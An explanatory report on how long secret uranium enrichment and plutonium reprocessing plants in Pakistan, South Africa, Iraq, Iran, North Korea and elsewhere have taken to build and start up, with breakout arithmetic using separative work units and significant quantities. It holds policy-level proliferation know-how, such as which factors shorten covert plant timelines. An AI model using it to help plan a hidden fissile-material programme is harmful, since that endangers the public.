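# How long secret enrichment and reprocessing plants take to build and start up, and what robotic construction could change

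## What a fissile material plant is and how its construction time is counted

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that sustains its explosion. Mined uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb depends on, and plutonium occurs in the ground only in traces. A state that cannot buy or steal fissile material therefore has to make it in an industrial plant. Public estimates of how long such a plant takes to build differ by years, partly because countries differ and partly because people start and stop the count at different events.

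### The two routes

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Most power reactors use fuel that is 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, defines highly enriched uranium as 20 percent or more, and weapon-grade uranium is usually about 90 percent. Nearly all enrichment today uses gas centrifuges, machines that spin a gaseous uranium compound at high speed. One centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so operators connect many of them in a group called a cascade.

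A large plant holds many cascades, which can start at different times, so a plant can operate while it is still under construction. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) reports that at Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment site, Iran began enriching in a first cascade of a newer centrifuge model in November 2020 and in a second in January 2021. Iran had begun installing another model there in October 2020.

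The plutonium route needs a reactor, which irradiates uranium fuel and turns a little of it into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant, which chemically separates the plutonium from the spent fuel. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2023) describes reprocessing as the only way to get enough plutonium for a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* points out that before the talks that led to its 2015 nuclear agreement with six world powers, Iran had no reprocessing plant and was years from completing the reactor at Arak, which it may have designed as a source of weapon plutonium.

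### Why the material usually takes longest

Iran's weapon project made faster progress on weapon design than on fissile material. In the late 1990s senior officials approved the Amad Plan, a secret effort to build five nuclear weapons by 2004. Within a few years its staff had acquired and refined weapon designs, tested conventional explosives and studied how to fit a warhead to a missile. According to Iran Watch, they mainly lacked the uranium or plutonium for a weapon. Iran had launched its centrifuge program in 1985 but did not announce until April 2006 that it had enriched uranium, to 3.6 percent.

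Those 21 years are a poor measure of technical difficulty because they include a war with Iraq and a period of negotiated suspension. But separating uranium isotopes is difficult, as American scientists found in the Second World War. The two isotopes differed too little for some methods to work, and every method was expensive. According to the Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, a business seeking profit would have given up. The United States continued because it feared a German bomb.

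The work on the weapon itself seems short by comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that when the 2015 agreement was concluded, American intelligence thought Iran would need about a year for this work and assumed it could be done while Iran produced the material. For a state with no plant, then, producing the material is very likely to determine how soon it can have a bomb. For a state with large plants already running, the weapon work takes longer than producing the material. By May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

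### Counting the material and the effort

The usual figure for "one bomb's worth" of material is the IAEA's significant quantity, which is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines it as roughly the amount from which one can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It allows for losses in processing and is not the same as a critical mass, the minimum that will sustain a chain reaction. The advisers who recommended the IAEA's detection goals offered their values, including this one, as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

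Analysts can choose different amounts. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, used about 27 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which follows from the IAEA figure. Lincy and Milhollin assume 20 kg, so their estimate of the time needed is shorter for the same plant on the same date.

The effort of enrichment has its own measure, the separative work unit or SWU. It counts work done, much as a kilowatt-hour counts energy, and a plant's capacity is the number of SWU it can deliver in a year. Heinonen gives about 5,000 SWU as the effort needed to turn natural uranium into one significant quantity of weapon-grade material. The minimum running time is then a division:

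running time in years = SWU required ÷ SWU delivered per year

A plant that delivers 5,000 SWU a year needs a year, and one that delivers 10,000 needs six months. With Lincy and Milhollin's smaller amount, the requirement falls to about 4,000 SWU and the larger plant needs a little under five months. Starting from partly enriched uranium cuts the requirement much further, because most of the work is done at low enrichment levels. By the time uranium reaches 60 percent, over 90 percent of the work is done. These times also assume that every machine runs continuously at its rated output, which a new plant seldom manages.

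A reprocessing plant's output, which is not measured in SWU, depends on how much spent fuel the plant can treat and how much plutonium that fuel contains.

### Five stages and their boundaries

For safeguards purposes, the IAEA divides the life of a nuclear facility into phases, the first three being planned, under construction and in operation. These phases are too coarse for studying how quickly a plant can be built and started up, because "under construction" covers both an excavation and a finished hall full of equipment that does not yet work, and delays at these two points have largely different causes. A finer division has five stages.

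| Stage | Begins when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and design | The government decides to build, or authorises the work | Digging or building starts at the site |
| Site and building | Digging or building starts | The hall or tunnel is ready for equipment |
| Fitting out | The first equipment goes in | A complete unit is ready for testing |
| Commissioning | Testing of that unit starts | The plant runs steadily on nuclear material |
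| Accumulation | Nuclear material first enters the process equipment | The plant has produced one significant quantity |

First feed, the date in the last row, falls within commissioning. Operators can test much of the plant without nuclear material, but the definition of commissioning requires steady running with it. The last two stages, commissioning and the interval from first feed to a significant quantity, therefore overlap. If a plant takes in uranium in January and runs badly until June before settling down, those months belong to both stages but count only once toward the project's total length.

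Other stages overlap too. Designers keep working after digging begins, and fitters can work in one hall while builders finish the next. The critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must be done one after another, determines how long a project takes. Saving a month on a task outside that chain does not make the project finish sooner.

The table excludes centrifuge manufacture, which takes place elsewhere, often before anyone has chosen a site. Manufacture can still delay the plant if the hall is finished before the centrifuges are ready. Having centrifuges in storage would avoid that delay, and fitting out could then go quickly. The IAEA has been unable to monitor Iran's centrifuge production since early 2021, and Iran Watch infers that Iran has had time to put machines into storage.

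### Why published durations disagree

Two Iranian plants that prepare uranium for enrichment, and so make no fissile material themselves, have unusually clear dates. Iran's atomic energy organisation approved a plant at Ardakan for making uranium concentrate in 1994, hired a company to build it in 1999 and acknowledged production there in 2003. The plant therefore took up to nine years from approval, or up to four from the contract. At Isfahan, a conversion plant turns the concentrate into the gaseous compound that centrifuges use. Iran gave the IAEA preliminary design information for it in July 2000, updated that information in April 2003 and began tests with nuclear material in May 2004. The time to those tests can be correctly given as almost four years from the preliminary information, thirteen months from the update, or about nine years from the foreign design that Iran says it received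 in the mid-1990s.

Construction time is harder to count for secret plants, because their early dates become public late or never. Iran Watch's history has Fordow, the enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, already under construction in late 2003, while the Carnegie Endowment (2014) reports that Iran resumed the tunnelling in 2006. The IAEA requires a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement to submit preliminary information on a new facility as soon as it decides to build, and more during design, construction and commissioning, which should establish the dates. A state that builds in secret doesn't submit this information, so outsiders rely on satellite images, defectors and captured documents. Satellite images can date the digging but are little help in dating the government's decision to build.

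The end date also depends on the definition of "operating", which may mean that one cascade has taken in uranium, that the plant has produced a significant quantity, or that every machine in the design is running. In 2015, by Heinonen's figures, Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges of its first model and another 9,000 that were not operating. If installation were the end point, all 18,000 would have counted as finished.

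In October 2003 Iran agreed with three European countries to suspend enrichment, which it later restarted. Calendar time at Natanz includes that pause, so it is the right measure of how long other states actually had. To estimate how fast Iran could have gone, an analyst would use working time, which leaves the pause out. Program time, the 21 years from 1985 to 2006, also covers learning the technology, which a state does not have to repeat for its second plant.

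Outsiders sometimes cannot tell which stage a plant has reached. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel's bombing campaign began that day, and they have not had access since. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential November 2026 report in which the IAEA says it does not know the plant's exact location or status, or whether it contains nuclear material. The site could be an empty tunnel or a plant close to first feed, and the time left before it could yield a significant quantity might differ by years between the two.

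### Breakout and sneak-out

Most of the short times reported in the news are breakout times. Breakout can mean a state abandoning its commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in the technical sense it means a state rushing to produce weapon material at known plants before anyone can stop it. Breakout time is how long the state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon, excluding the time needed to build the weapon itself. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* argues that this exclusion is misleading, and that counting only one weapon makes the figure more misleading, because a state that wanted better odds would plan for several weapons and need longer.

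In a sneak-out, the state produces the material at a secret plant instead. Heinonen describes a mixed case, in which a state enriches uranium partway at a declared site and finishes at a hidden one. According to Lincy and Milhollin, no country has ever diverted inspected material and dashed for a weapon. They argue that the state would risk discovery before it succeeded and would invite an attack on the plants it was using. American intelligence long judged that Iran would be more likely to use a covert plant, but the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether that is still the view. It adds that neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described any evidence of covert production in Iran.

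Breakout time became the standard figure largely because it suited the negotiations. The talks before 2015 concerned known plants, where the parties could specify limits on machines and stocks, and breakout time turned those limits into one number. A State Department official later called it useful for quantifying American goals and for "selling" the deal politically. The agreement aimed for a breakout time of at least one year, assuming Iran would use its declared facilities.

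Breakout time is of little use for estimating how long a new plant would take to build. A breakout time of a week means a week of running cascades that are already housed, installed and commissioned. When the IAEA estimates conversion times, meaning how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into metal weapon components, it similarly assumes that all the necessary facilities exist and that the operators have tested the processes.

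The estimate of "probably less than one week", made in May 2025, depended on Iran's enrichment plants as well as its enriched uranium. In June, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran (Murphy, 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when the bombing began, and its director general says the stockpile is still in the country.

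Iran Watch has since published new estimates of how long secret sites would take to produce five weapons' worth of uranium. They range from under a month to several years, depending mostly on how much material and equipment Iran can recover. Iran Watch states that the estimates exclude the time needed to build a plant and to install and prepare the centrifuges. The surviving uranium would shorten production and might allow a smaller plant, but Iran would still need a working plant to enrich it.

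## How long covert enrichment plants have taken

Outsiders can date at least some stages of eight secret or half-secret enrichment plants in five countries. North Korea built the fastest well-dated case of a wholly new plant, going from bare ground to a hall containing centrifuges in about eighteen months. At Fordow, Iran took about nine years from the first tunnelling to first feeding uranium into centrifuges. Where the evidence is good enough to separate the stages, putting up a surface building took a small part of the total time.

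### Four first plants

Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, began with centrifuge designs that its director, A. Q. Khan, brought home from the Netherlands in December 1975. He had worked there for a subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. The government gave him his own organisation in July 1976, and work on the Kahuta site started that year. Khan later said that his staff first enriched uranium in April 1978. They did this at a small pilot site at Sihala, not at Kahuta. He dated the first weapon-grade material to about early 1983, roughly six and a half years after he set up the organisation. No inspector has ever checked these dates, and Khan often boasted about how fast he worked. American assessments from the mid-1980s roughly agree with his dates.

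South Africa built its Y-Plant, at Valindaba near Pretoria, publicly but hid its purpose, which was to make uranium for weapons. The prime minister announced in 1970 that the country had developed its own enrichment process and would build a pilot plant. Waldo Stumpf, who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation when it opened its records, published the construction and operating dates. Construction began in late 1970, the first stages ran by the end of 1974, and the whole plant began running in March 1977. Operators drew off the first highly enriched uranium in January 1978, seven years after construction began. A breakdown stopped production from August 1979 until 1981. IAEA inspectors went through the operating records in the 1990s, so this is one of the best-documented cases.

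Iraq chose electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to pull uranium isotopes apart. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and then dropped it as too costly. Construction at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, began in about 1987. Iraqi staff started installing separators in February 1990 and had eight running by September. American-led bombing ended the project in January 1991. By then, Tarmiya had produced less than a kilogram of uranium, all of it low-enriched. Iraq took about three years to reach first feed and never reached steady production. The dates come from Iraqi declarations and documents that inspectors compared after the war.

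Natanz counts as two plants because Iran built a pilot plant and a much larger main plant there. Digging began in about 2001. By February 2003, when the IAEA's director general first visited, Iran had installed over a hundred centrifuge casings in the pilot hall. It fed uranium into a single machine there in June 2003 and into a ten-machine cascade in August. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment in October 2003, resumed it early in 2006, and started feeding uranium into the main halls early in 2007, about six years after digging began.

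The suspension accounts for a little over two of those six years, but subtracting it would understate the construction time, because work on the main halls continued while enrichment was stopped. With no pause, Iran took the pilot plant from digging to first feed in about two and a half years, using a design and parts bought from Khan's network and drawing on several years of testing in a Tehran workshop. The main halls reached steady production in about 2008, and even then the machines ran well below their rated output.

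### Fordow's three starting dates

Iran declared Fordow to the IAEA in September 2009 and said it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build the plant. Iran said it had been preparing protected sites in case of attack, and that its atomic energy organisation had asked for one as a backup for Natanz. In November 2009 the IAEA reported that satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006.

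The images alone were consistent with Iran's account, since Iran could have dug the tunnels for some other use and reassigned them in 2007. The evidence against that account came from the archive of weapon-program documents that Israel seized in Tehran in 2018. Those documents describe an underground enrichment plant called Al Ghadir as part of the Amad Plan, which Iran halted in 2003. The plant they describe closely matches the Fordow site. If it was Fordow, Iran was digging an enrichment plant there from about 2002.

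When inspectors first entered Fordow in October 2009, they found construction well advanced but no centrifuges. Iran first fed uranium into centrifuges there on 14 December 2011. That was a little over four years after Iran says it decided to build the plant, more than five years after work resumed in 2006, and about nine years after digging began in 2002. Starting from 2006 or 2007 is right for estimating how fast Iran can turn a tunnel into a plant, while starting from 2002 is right for estimating how long other states could in principle have noticed something.

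Even by the shortest count, Fordow took a long time for a country that already had a working enrichment plant, in large part because it was exposed in September 2009. Iran then changed the plant's declared purpose more than once, and settled only in 2011 on moving its production of 20 percent enriched uranium there. By late 2012 it had installed nearly 2,800 centrifuges at Fordow but was feeding uranium to only about 700 of them. Iran never explained why the others were idle, but they suggest that political choice, rather than the speed of installation, limited the plant's operation.

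### Kangson and the first Yongbyon plant

Most of the fast cases are in North Korea, where the evidence about what happened inside the plants is poorest. Inspectors have not been in the country since April 2009. The IAEA's annual report on the country, *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), states that without access the agency cannot confirm whether a plant is operating, how it is configured or what its purpose is.

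North Korea's oldest known enrichment plant is at Kangson, outside Pyongyang. Lewis and Lair (2025), who study North Korean sites from satellite images, show it under construction in 2002. A table in *Keeping up with the Kangs* (Lair, 2026) gives its completion date as 5 April 2003. That date can only refer to the building, because nobody outside North Korea saw the interior until state media published photographs in September 2024, without naming the site. American intelligence reportedly thought the plant was running as early as 2003, but no public evidence shows, even to within several years, when uranium was first fed into the centrifuges. In August 2024 the IAEA still described Kangson only as a complex that shared features with the enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

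Analysts have reason for such caution. In the late 1990s the United States suspected that North Korea had a nuclear installation under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, but an American inspection in 1999 found no such plant. *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites the episode as a warning against labelling a North Korean site from images alone.

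In November 2010 North Korea showed its first enrichment plant at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre, to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory. He saw about 2,000 centrifuges. His hosts told him that they had started work in April 2009, finished a few days before he came, and were already enriching uranium, though he could not verify that the centrifuges were running. Those dates give nineteen months, close to the usual figure of "about 18 months". The start date is credible because IAEA inspectors had been living at Yongbyon until that same April and could hardly have missed earlier work. Lair dates the hall's completion to June 2010, which would leave five months for any remaining work inside.

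Nineteen months is nevertheless a poor guide to how long a new plant takes. North Korea installed the centrifuges in a building once used for fuel fabrication, so it skipped most of the site work. It had also been working on enrichment for a decade or more. Lewis and Lair report that Khan supplied centrifuges in exchange for missiles in the 1990s, and they cite customs data on parts that North Korea imported in the early 2000s. Hecker concluded at the time that North Korea could not have built the plant so quickly unless its staff had already built and run centrifuges elsewhere. They may have done so at Kangson.

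North Korea then expanded the Yongbyon plant. Lair dates a second hall to July 2013. The IAEA found that a modest annex was built in eight months, between September 2021 and May 2022, and by 2024 it saw signs that the annex was operating.

### The second Yongbyon plant, 2024 to 2026

The newest plant is the only one in the world whose exterior construction outsiders have been able to follow almost from the start. *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025), by 38North, a research group that monitors North Korea, reports that an image from 9 December 2024 shows a grid of new holes on either side of an old support building, about two kilometres from the existing centrifuge halls. By late January workers had torn down the old building, showing that the holes were for the pillars of one large structure, and were building a security wall around it. The frame was standing by 30 March 2025,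 a roof covered the central hall by 10 April, and the exterior was complete by 26 May.

Other observers' dates differ by days. CSIS puts the first digging in mid-December and says the exterior was largely complete on 6 June. In its August 2025 report, the IAEA said that work started in December and the exterior was finished in May, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*, which cites a Japanese newspaper. A shell as large as Kangson's thus took about five and a half months to build.

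The visible pace of work then slowed. In June 2025 workers were starting on several support buildings, and supplies lay on the ground beside the main hall. Power supply, emergency generators and cooling equipment appeared later. On 2 March 2026, nine months after the shell was finished, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that internal fitting was "likely underway". A CSIS image of 2 April shows more than a dozen unidentified objects along one side of the building, and images from the previous four months show vehicles and groups of people, probably workers. CSIS infers from all this that the interior was still unfinished.

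Kurs' *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026), a Ukrainian digest of South Korean press reports, says that the IAEA saw one part of the cooling system running early in 2026. If so, North Korea was testing part of the plant while workers were still installing equipment elsewhere, but it had not necessarily fed in any uranium.

On 3 June 2026 state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges, without giving a location. Five days later, Grossi said the interior shown was consistent with what the agency had observed of the new Yongbyon building. Davenport's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026) translates the state newspaper's description of the plant as "newly commissioned", while 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) translates it as "newly-inaugurated". The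 difference matters because a plant can be inaugurated months before commissioning ends.

The time from the first holes to the photographs was six days short of eighteen months. The shell took at most five and a half months of that, so even if North Korea had put it up overnight, twelve months of work inside would have remained.

In its annual report of 28 August 2026, the IAEA identified the building in the June photographs as the second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing them with satellite images taken during construction. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026), which carries a Reuters account of the report, the photographs indicate that cascades were installed on both floors, and the agency judged that the building could hold up to 28 cascades.

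Some coverage reported that the plant holds 28 cascades, when the original wording was that it could hold them. The headline of Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026) describes the cascades as already in place. Further down, the article cites Voice of America's report that the IAEA said it could not confirm the number of centrifuges in each cascade, how well they perform, or the rate at which they are operating. The agency therefore gave no estimate of how much highly enriched uranium the plant could make. So the public record has no date of first feed for this plant and no confirmation that it has reached steady production.

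Two independent estimates of the plant's capacity, both based on the same published photographs, differ by about a factor of two. Lair's table lists 28 cascades, 4,592 centrifuges and an output of 85 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. An analysis for the London organisation VERTIC, which Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC* summarises, also finds 28 cascades but counts about 9,184 centrifuges and estimates an output of around 160 kg a year. The disagreement does not affect the construction dates, but it changes how long the plant would need to produce enough material for a bomb.

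During the June visit, Kim said that North Korea's capacity for weapon-grade material had more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. By Lair's counts, the country had 52 cascades before 2021 and 76 at the end of 2025, excluding the new plant, an increase of less than half. The new plant's 28 cascades bring the total to 104, double the earlier count. Kim's claim is roughly right only if he included the new plant, which fitters were still working on in the spring of 2026.

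### The Kangson annex: machines in months, operation much later

The dates for a second recent case, an annex at Kangson, suggest the opposite about how soon a plant is in use after it is displayed. The IAEA saw construction begin in February 2024 and the exterior complete by early April. On 13 September 2024, state media published photographs of Kim in an enrichment plant, and Lair identifies one of the rooms as the new annex, with cascades installed. Going from bare ground to installed machines had taken about seven months. But the IAEA's August 2026 report dates the first signs of operation in the annex to January 2026, sixteen months after the photographs.

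Nobody outside North Korea knows what happened in between. The machines may have needed long testing, or the plant may have lacked uranium to feed them. The annex may also have run for some time before showing any sign visible from above, since the IAEA was inferring operation from satellite images and other open sources. Lair identified the room by its proportions and could be wrong, but had good material to compare it with.

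If the sixteen-month lag is real, and the new Yongbyon plant has a similar lag after June 2026, its first signs of operation would appear in about October 2027. If North Korea's statement to Hecker in 2010 is the better guide, the plant may already have been enriching uranium when Kim walked through it. The evidence so far is not enough to tell which is right.

North Korea built a further extension to the original Yongbyon plant between mid-September and late October 2026, according to Grossi's statement to the board, carried in The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Lair thinks the extension is probably for more centrifuges, since the images show no interior walls, but acknowledges that its awkward position could mean an administrative use. Six weeks is the shortest building time in the North Korean record, but this was a small annex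 on a site that already had power, roads and a workforce.

### The dates side by side

The table lists the plants in order of groundbreaking, with the Kangson annex as a separate entry. "Unknown" means no reliable date is public.

| Plant | Groundbreaking | Building finished | First feed | Steady production | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-Plant, South Africa | Late 1970 | Unknown | End of 1974, first stages only | From 1977; long stoppage 1979–81 | Good: official account, and inspectors checked the records |
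| Kahuta, Pakistan | 1976 | Unknown | Unknown; pilot site at Sihala, April 1978 | About 1983 | Weak: mainly Khan's own statements |
| Tarmiya, Iraq | About 1987 | About 1989 | 1990 | Never reached | Good: post-war inspections and Iraqi documents |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2001 | Pilot hall by early 2003; main halls about 2004 | Pilot plant June 2003; main plant early 2007 | About 2008, below rated output | Good from 2003, when inspections began; fair before |
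| Fordow, Iran | About 2002 from images and archive; Iran says 2007 | About 2010 | December 2011 | 2012, in part of the plant | Good from 2009; disputed before |
| Kangson, North Korea | By 2002 | April 2003 | Unknown | Unknown | Fair for the exterior; very weak for operation |
| First Yongbyon plant, North Korea | April 2009, refit of an existing building | By June 2010 | By November 2010, according to North Korea | Unknown | Fair: one expert visit, no measurements |
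| Kangson annex, North Korea | February 2024 | Early April 2024 | Unknown; signs of operation January 2026 | Unknown | Good for the exterior; weak for operation |
| Second Yongbyon plant, North Korea | December 2024 | May–June 2025 | Unknown; cascades shown June 2026 | Unknown | Good for the exterior; weak for the interior |

The plants with good evidence of steady production are all old, and most took a long time to build and start up. For the faster plants, there is excellent evidence of when the roof went on but almost none of when uranium enrichment began. Comparing total times therefore partly means comparing the time to reach production in one country with the time to reach a stage of construction visible in photographs in another.

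### Why some plants went faster

A proven design is the clearest advantage. South Africa was developing a process that no other country had used for a full plant, and took over two years to get from the first working stages to the whole plant. North Korea has built much the same building several times. Lewis and Lair note that halls at Kangson and Yongbyon are almost exactly as long as the original ones at Kahuta, which suggests that Khan's help extended to the buildings. But state media said that North Korea's newest plant uses "more sophisticated technologies", and if that means a new centrifuge, the country gave up part of the advantage.

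Fitting out a plant quickly also requires a ready supply of centrifuges. At Kangson, centrifuges were in the annex within about five months of the shell's completion, which left little time to make some 2,000 of them from scratch. North Korea either had them in storage or was already producing them quickly. At Tarmiya, by contrast, Iraq was still making and installing its first separators three years after construction began, and only a few of the planned units were running when the site was bombed.

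Foreign supply helped Pakistan, Iran and North Korea avoid years of development. It was not enough for Libya, which began buying from Khan's network in the 1990s and paid for designs and for parts for thousands of centrifuges. When Libya renounced its weapons program in December 2003, it had assembled only a few small test cascades. It lacked the engineers and industry to complete a plant. Purchased parts seem to save time mainly for states that could nearly have made the parts themselves.

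The effect of experienced staff is harder to judge, because programmes tend to acquire experience along with designs and machines. The closest thing to a test is a comparison of Natanz and Fordow. Iran already had a working plant and trained operators when it fitted out Fordow, yet Fordow took longer to reach first feed than the Natanz pilot plant had, whichever date is used for Fordow's start. Experience evidently did not make up for the delays caused by tunnelling, the site's exposure and changes of plan.

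Surface buildings go up quickly. The four recent North Korean building shells with known start and finish dates took between six weeks and eight months, depending on size and perhaps urgency. Underground construction has taken years at Fordow and at Pickaxe Mountain, a newer Iranian tunnel site near Natanz. Iran accepted the delay for protection. A state that expects an attack will often build underground too, so the North Korean building times do not apply to it.

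Political interruptions can delay a plant more than anything else. The suspension stopped enrichment at Natanz for more than two years, and Fordow was delayed by a break in work between 2004 and 2006 and by the reversals after its exposure. Iraq lost its plant because of a war it had started. North Korea has had no comparable interruption since inspectors left in 2009. It also no longer has much reason to fear discovery, and now publishes photographs of its enrichment plants, though usually without giving their locations. Its pace at Yongbyon therefore doesn't show whether it could build as fast while trying hard to stay hidden.

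### How far the record can be generalised

North Korea's recent projects had all these advantages at once: a repeated design, a supply of centrifuges, experienced staff, surface sites and no pauses. The table therefore cannot show which mattered most, or how much time a state would lose by lacking one. Its nine rows also overstate the evidence, because they cover only five national programs. Four rows are North Korean, two are Iranian, and the centrifuge plants in three of the five countries trace back to Khan. Five programs, with that much overlap, are too few for a meaningful average.

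The record is also skewed because it includes only plants that someone exposed or that their owners chose to reveal. Other states have more time to notice a plant that takes nine years than one built quickly, which may start producing unseen, so the known cases probably over-represent slow projects. Kangson was very likely an enrichment plant for fifteen years before the public heard of it. North Korea is also believed to enrich uranium at Kusong, for which no construction dates are public. But the table omits projects that ended early, such as Libya's, which makes building a plant look more likely to succeed than it is.

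A country that already runs enrichment plants, makes its own centrifuges and builds on the surface can go from groundbreaking to installed cascades in eighteen months, as North Korea did at Yongbyon in view of satellites. The installed cascades may then take anywhere from almost no time to sixteen months to show signs of operation. A country's first plant has taken longer. Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, at its main plant at Natanz, each took about seven years to reach sustained production or make their first highly enriched uranium, and Iraq did neither.

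Iran today fits neither group. It has the designs, the staff and possibly centrifuges in storage, which suggests that a new secret plant could take about as long as North Korea's. But Iran prefers to build in tunnels, it has lost its operating plants to bombing, and its adversaries are watching for such a project. Eighteen months may be too short an estimate because it is based on another country's surface buildings, and seven years may be too long because it doesn't account for what Iran has already learned.

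## How long reprocessing plants have taken, and the four-to-six-month estimate

There is less evidence on how long plutonium plants take than on enrichment plants. The best-dated secret plant, in North Korea, separated its first plutonium about two years after construction began, and three years later it still lacked more than half its equipment. Yet in 1977 American engineers estimated that a state could have a minimal plant running in four to six months. That estimate is untested because no state is known to have built such a plant.

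### Hanford's wartime plant

The United States built the first large reprocessing plant, T Plant, at Hanford in Washington State during the Second World War. Digging began in 1943, but DuPont, the company in charge, was short of workers and had no final blueprints. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, DuPont stopped work on the separation plants that summer to concentrate on the first reactor, and by the end of the year it had dug only two huge holes for them. The Department of Energy's *T Plant, Chemical Separation Building* gives December 1944 as the completion date, and the plant was separating plutonium by early 1945. That is about a year and a half from the start of digging, including the months when work was stopped.

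The pause probably caused little delay. T Plant had no fuel to process until the reactor had irradiated some, and the reactor did not start until September 1944. For most of 1943, the critical path ran through the reactor rather than T Plant.

North Korea also needed eighteen months for its second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, but its effort is hardly comparable to Hanford. The National Park Service's *About Hanford* says that the Army and DuPont recruited nearly 100,000 workers between 1943 and 1945, and that nearly 50,000 were living in the construction camp at the peak. They were building three reactors and several chemical plants at once, so only some of them worked on T Plant. American engineers had also already built a smaller version of T Plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Hanford is good evidence of how fast a rich country at war could build a very large plant of a new kind, but poor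 evidence of how fast a small state could build one while trying to stay unnoticed.

### Dimona and Yongbyon

Israel hid its reprocessing plant at Dimona, in the Negev desert, so well that its dates are still uncertain. France helped build the site under a secret agreement. In 1960 the US government had no detailed knowledge of that agreement and did not know it included a French-designed reprocessing plant, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. The CIA's first special estimate on Dimona, in December 1960, described a reactor complex under construction. The reactor started up in 1963, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Plutonium Production*.

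American teams toured Dimona in 1961 and 1964 and left believing that it had no separation plant. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz quotes the 1964 team as concluding that, without outside help, Israel would need two or three years after deciding to build separation facilities and make a device. This was a reasonable guess at how long a plant takes, but as a forecast about Israel it counted from the wrong date, because the plant had been part of Israel's agreement with France since before 1961. Israel has never published dates for the plant's construction or first separation.

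The dates for North Korea's plant at Yongbyon, which it calls the Radiochemical Laboratory, are better known because inspectors got inside. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* dates the start of construction to around 1987. Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, visited in May 1992 and reported that the plant was about 80 percent complete but had only about 40 percent of its equipment. His hosts said they had ordered the rest. They also said they had separated plutonium there only once, in the spring of 1990, and obtained about 100 grams.

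Inspectors could check that claim. One component of plutonium decays into americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly how long ago someone purified the plutonium. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, reports that samples from the plant showed signs of separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plant therefore first separated plutonium about two years after construction began, when it was far from fully equipped.

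A first separation can produce much less plutonium than a significant quantity, which is 8 kg. The IAEA could not tell whether North Korea had concealed grams or kilograms. Albright thought that 6 to 13 kg was possible, which could be below or above a significant quantity. North Korea also had some experience by 1987. By its own account, its scientists had separated grams of plutonium in another laboratory in 1975.

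Their plant was not well hidden either. *Assessing Iran's Plutonium Reprocessing Capabilities* (Boureston and Ferguson, 2004) describes a six-storey building 192 metres long. By 1989, the year the plant first separated plutonium, the press was reporting a suspected separation plant at Yongbyon. Inspectors first saw inside it three years later.

### Plants built in the open

India built its first reprocessing plant openly, at Trombay near Bombay, though it later used plutonium from the plant in its 1974 nuclear test. The Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones* dates the first extraction of plutonium there to 1964. India founded the Trombay research centre in 1957, so the plant took at most seven years and probably much less. Britain began its second plant at Sellafield in 1960 and commissioned it in 1964.

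China's newest plants, at Jinta in Gansu province, are much larger and have taken longer. Each can treat 200 tonnes of spent power-reactor fuel a year. According to Zhang (2026), in *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant*, construction of the first plant began in 2015, installation of the process equipment began in about 2020, and the plant was operating by mid-2025 or perhaps late 2024. Preparing the site and constructing the building thus took about five years, and installing and commissioning the equipment took about another five. China has announced none of this. Zhang used satellite images and purchasing documents, and inferred that the plant was operating partly from plumes above the facility that supplies its steam.

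The second Jinta plant is more useful for judging how much time could be saved. China started building it in late 2019, and by November 2024 it looked as complete as the first, so the same organisation took about half as long to build a plant of the same size on the same site. Zhang thinks it may already be running, years before the expected date of 2030. Repeating a design seems to have helped here, as it did with North Korea's enrichment halls. But repetition doesn't guarantee that a plant will start on time. Even when the building is finished, the plant may not be ready to run, as at Rokkasho in Japan, where the owner has repeatedly postponed start-up.

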